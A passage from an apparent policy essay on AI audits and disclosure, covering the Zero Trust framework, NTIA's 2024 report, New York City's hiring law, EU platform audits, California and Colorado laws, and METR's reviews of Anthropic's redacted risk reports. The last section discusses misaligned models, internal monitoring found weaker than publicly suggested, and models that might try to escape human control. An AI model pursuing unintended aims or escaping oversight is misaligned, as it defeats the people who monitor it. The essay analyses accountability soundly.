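These replies work fairly well against the claim that audits must replace stronger rules, since a legislature can pass both an audit requirement and a ban. They don't address the political risk, which is that legislators have limited time and companies have reason to steer them towards the option that costs less. AI Now had decent evidence that industry was comfortable with audits and voluntary frameworks, but it didn't name a prohibition that legislators had dropped in favour of an audit rule. Its point about the burden is harder to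 answer, because most proposals for improving audits need more work from outside experts or affected people, and someone has to pay for it.

### What "Zero Trust AI Governance" asked for

Accountable Tech (2023) presented the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC, 2023) as an antidote to self-regulation. The framework has three principles: enforce existing laws immediately, adopt clear prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful.

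The proposed bans include predictive policing, emotion recognition, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. The groups would also bar dominant cloud providers from owning large-scale commercial AI products. An audit would not have led to that rule, because the groups object to the providers' market power, not to how any one system performs.

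For systems that remained legal, Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC drew on drug regulation. A drug company must test its product and show regulators the results before selling it, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. The groups said they were not necessarily calling for an equivalent agency for AI, but they wanted strong requirements before deployment. Companies would have to document foreseeable harms and show that their systems work as advertised. After approval, a public version of the documentation would go into a federal database.

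They criticised regimes that rely mainly on auditing, especially by a company's own staff or contractors, arguing that these strengthen industry leaders, overburden small businesses and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They still wanted companies to conduct civil-rights and privacy impact assessments every year. Third-party auditors with full access to the data would check the assessments, and the public could read them in a central repository. Companies would also have to tell users when they are dealing with AI, explain the system's main parameters and provide an easy way to complain.

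Zero Trust differs from a disclosure rule mainly when the evidence is missing or bad. A disclosure rule lets a company release its system and wait for a regulator or a lawyer to act on the audit, while Zero Trust would require the company to make its case before release. That is a much stronger protection, but it brings back the earlier problems, because someone has to decide how much disparity counts as harm and check the company's proof.

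The ban would give the rejected applicant a simpler argument, because an employer that let software alone turn her down would have broken the law whatever its selection rates were. But the groups did not define "fully automated", so an employer might avoid the ban by having a recruiter glance at each recommendation. AI Now itself had warned that human review is usually superficial because people tend to defer to the algorithm. To enforce the ban, an inspector would have to find out how often recruiters overrule the software.

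## What NTIA recommended and what published audits have achieved

NTIA published its report in March 2024, about seven months after the Zero Trust framework appeared. It recommended none of the framework's bans, but it accepted that the government should require independent audits of some AI systems, a requirement several business groups had opposed.

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) makes eight recommendations in three groups. Under "guidance", federal agencies would write guidelines for audits and auditors, standardise what companies disclose, and work out how liability law applies to AI. Under "support", they would pay for test datasets, computing power, trained staff and research. Under "regulatory requirements", they would require audits of high-risk systems where needed, build expertise for the whole government, and make federal contractors adopt sound AI practices.

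Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA at the time, told reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health. NTIA's report also treats systems that threaten people's rights as high risk, so a hiring program could qualify.

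Goodman was more cautious about timing. She wrote that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, because the audit profession was still immature, and that some requirements might have to start late. But she also expected requirements to help the profession mature, which seems right because few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to buy an audit.

### Who would see the results

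Goodman wanted the public to receive some information about AI systems, while sensitive information might go only to groups trusted to protect it, including the government. Companies would produce versions for different readers, such as a short label like the one on packaged food and a technical document for experts.

NTIA also proposed a national registry of audits, the recommendation closest to what the groups wanted. The executive summary describes it as a registry of "AI system audits", but the detailed recommendation says "disclosable AI system audits" and doesn't define "disclosable". If companies can keep audits out by calling them trade secrets, the registry could be nearly empty. The word leaves much the same gap as the Blueprint's "whenever possible", which EPIC had cited.

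Goodman was firmer about methods, recommending that auditors disclose their methodological choices and the criteria they use to judge their own independence, especially while the field lacks agreed standards. An auditor who followed only this recommendation could explain how they tested a hiring program without reporting how many women it rejected.

Goodman was wary of making companies' own assessments public. BSA, a software trade association, had told NTIA that mandatory publication would lead to "less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues", and she agreed that outside scrutiny might discourage rigorous self-examination. Data & Society, by contrast, had wanted the public to see impact assessments. NTIA's report uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, so a company's internal tests could stay private even if the government published every audit.

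Goodman gave good evidence that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. She compared the documents that developers release alongside their models. Meta listed the sources of the training data for its first LLaMA model and the percentage from each. For LLaMA 2, it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or explain how it had built the dataset. BigScience, a research project, released a detailed account of the training data for its BLOOMZ model. Readers can't easily compare these models, or tell whether a developer withheld a missing detail or never measured it.

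NTIA wrote that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because someone, such as a regulator, a court or a customer, has to act on the information.

### What NTIA took from the groups

Goodman cited the groups often. She repeated CDT's warning about captured auditors, borrowed Data & Society's definition of certification, and quoted the Zero Trust framework's requirement that companies prove their products are not harmful. She agreed that companies should be responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed. But she worried that making every company obtain approval before release would protect the largest firms from new competitors. She recommended that the government consider such a requirement for certain high-risk systems, such as those in health care and finance.

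None of the eight recommendations changes who chooses or pays the auditor, so commercial auditors would still depend on their clients. NTIA would fund outside evaluators through prizes, bounties and research support, which would help academics who can't afford to test a large system. The government would also build the capacity to run its own evaluations and check that private auditors were doing an adequate job.

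Goodman's list of what an audit should cover includes whether the company adequately sought and used the views of workers, consumers and communities. She also wanted affected people to help develop standards, but found that buying the standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. Members of the public could read the draft of one relevant standard only through a member organisation.

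The report does little directly for the rejected job applicant. NTIA supported a government meeting of legal experts, affected communities and others to discuss liability, but it didn't recommend a right to an explanation or an appeal.

### After January 2025

NTIA couldn't make its recommendations binding. In a fact sheet, it promised to work with companies on accountability and with other parts of government to support the recommendations. Goodman called the work a natural follow-on to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, under which agencies were already writing testing guidance.

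President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, in January 2025. NTIA's 2024 recommendations, which included audit requirements, therefore lost the programme they built on. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The same order told the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to make states ineligible for some broadband funding if the department judged their AI laws onerous.

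The best evidence on mandatory publication therefore comes from a city and from Europe.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the selection or scoring rates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. It also gives each rate as a fraction of the highest group's rate. For the original screening program in the earlier example, the women's figure would be 0.70. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it uses such a tool.

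The city set no pass mark and left it to readers to use the numbers. An employer could post the 0.70 and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices about the tools from 13.

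The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool at all. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, since the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at each recommendation can argue that none of these applies. Employers make this judgement privately, so outsiders can't tell whether one that published no audit broke the law.

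The city had trouble telling them apart too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers, his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one. The results show that the agency was missing problems that other officials could find. They don't give a violation rate for the whole city, because the violations were only potential and the group of companies was small.

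DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to his newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, and applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

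Few employers published an audit under the law, so its record is weak evidence about whether published audits change companies. It is much better evidence that a publication rule fails when companies decide privately whether it applies to them. One remedy would be to require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a brief explanation. PwC had made a similar suggestion to NTIA. NTIA's proposed registry of high-risk AI deployments would also help, because inspectors could look for listed tools with no matching audit.

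### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, avoids this problem. The European Commission designates the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so everyone knows which companies must be audited. The annual audits are much broader than a table of selection rates. They cover each company's duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society.

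The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Goodman noted that the auditor must be independent of the platform and free of conflicts of interest, taking into account any other work it did for the platform in the preceding 12 months. The Act also forbids fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules remove some obvious conflicts, but ten years of annual fees still give an auditor plenty of reason to keep the client happy, which was CDT's concern.

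The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with a report on how it has responded to the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential business information, serious security weaknesses, and material that could undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full version and the reasons for each removal, so they can check whether the platform removed too much. Consumer Reports had proposed a similar system with two versions of the report.

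Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and the large accounting firms did much of the auditing. These firms know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, but judging whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers takes different skills. The field also has no accepted standard for how much harm is too much.

The Commission's first fine under the Act is a rough check on how useful the reports have been. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before X published an audit, so a published audit can't have prompted the case. The groups had hoped that public readers would help with this work, but in this case a regulator did it using its own powers of investigation. Later reports may still help regulators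 or researchers.

### What California and Colorado keep from the public

Two American state laws divide the information between the public and the government differently. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

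Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal. They must also keep the original for five years. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so no outsider has to check a company's published account of its risks.

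Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI was closer to the groups' main concerns, since it covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Companies using such systems would have to assess their impact every year. The attorney general could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The public would see only a general statement about which systems a company used and how it managed the risk of discrimination. A person who received an adverse decision would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

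Under Colorado's approach, unlike with a published audit, the rejected applicant would learn that the program had contributed to *her* rejection, and the employer would have to let her appeal. But she still wouldn't see how the program treated other women. Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to what they first decided to require than to what companies must do now.

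### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have begun to report how much the public versions of reports on the most advanced models leave out. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). One section assesses the chance that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the work its models do inside the company.

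METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

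Someone who read only the public version could therefore reasonably have overestimated the monitoring. This is one case, and redactions don't necessarily flatter a company. A company might also redact evidence of a strong defence so that attackers can't study it. Because readers can't tell which kind of evidence is missing, it makes sense to be less confident in any conclusion that depends on a redacted passage, rather than assume the hidden evidence resembles what was published.

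The public learned of the problem only because METR was able to publish its view. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. That is to the company's credit, but the veto is still a serious weakness. If a company vetoes a critical review, the public may never learn that it existed, which is the selective release that Data & Society warned about in 2023. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

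METR published two more reviews in November, after Anthropic had given it far more access. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

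Readers can't check conclusions like these. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that such judgements can affect how a company applies its safety policy. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

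Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise, METR's assessment in February and March 2026 of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions flagged in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the public version of that report more than the November assessment, though both have gaps.

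A statement like this does a company little harm, because the reviewer can say that a redaction mattered without revealing what it covered. Lawmakers could require one from every outside auditor and forbid companies to veto it. That would be a modest addition to SB 53, which already requires developers to justify their redactions but lets them describe the removed material themselves.

The public still has to trust the reviewer. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". She also points out that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. A hiring audit can report that a program passed 35% of women, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model might try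 to escape human control. Outside experts therefore need to see the evidence and argue about what it means.
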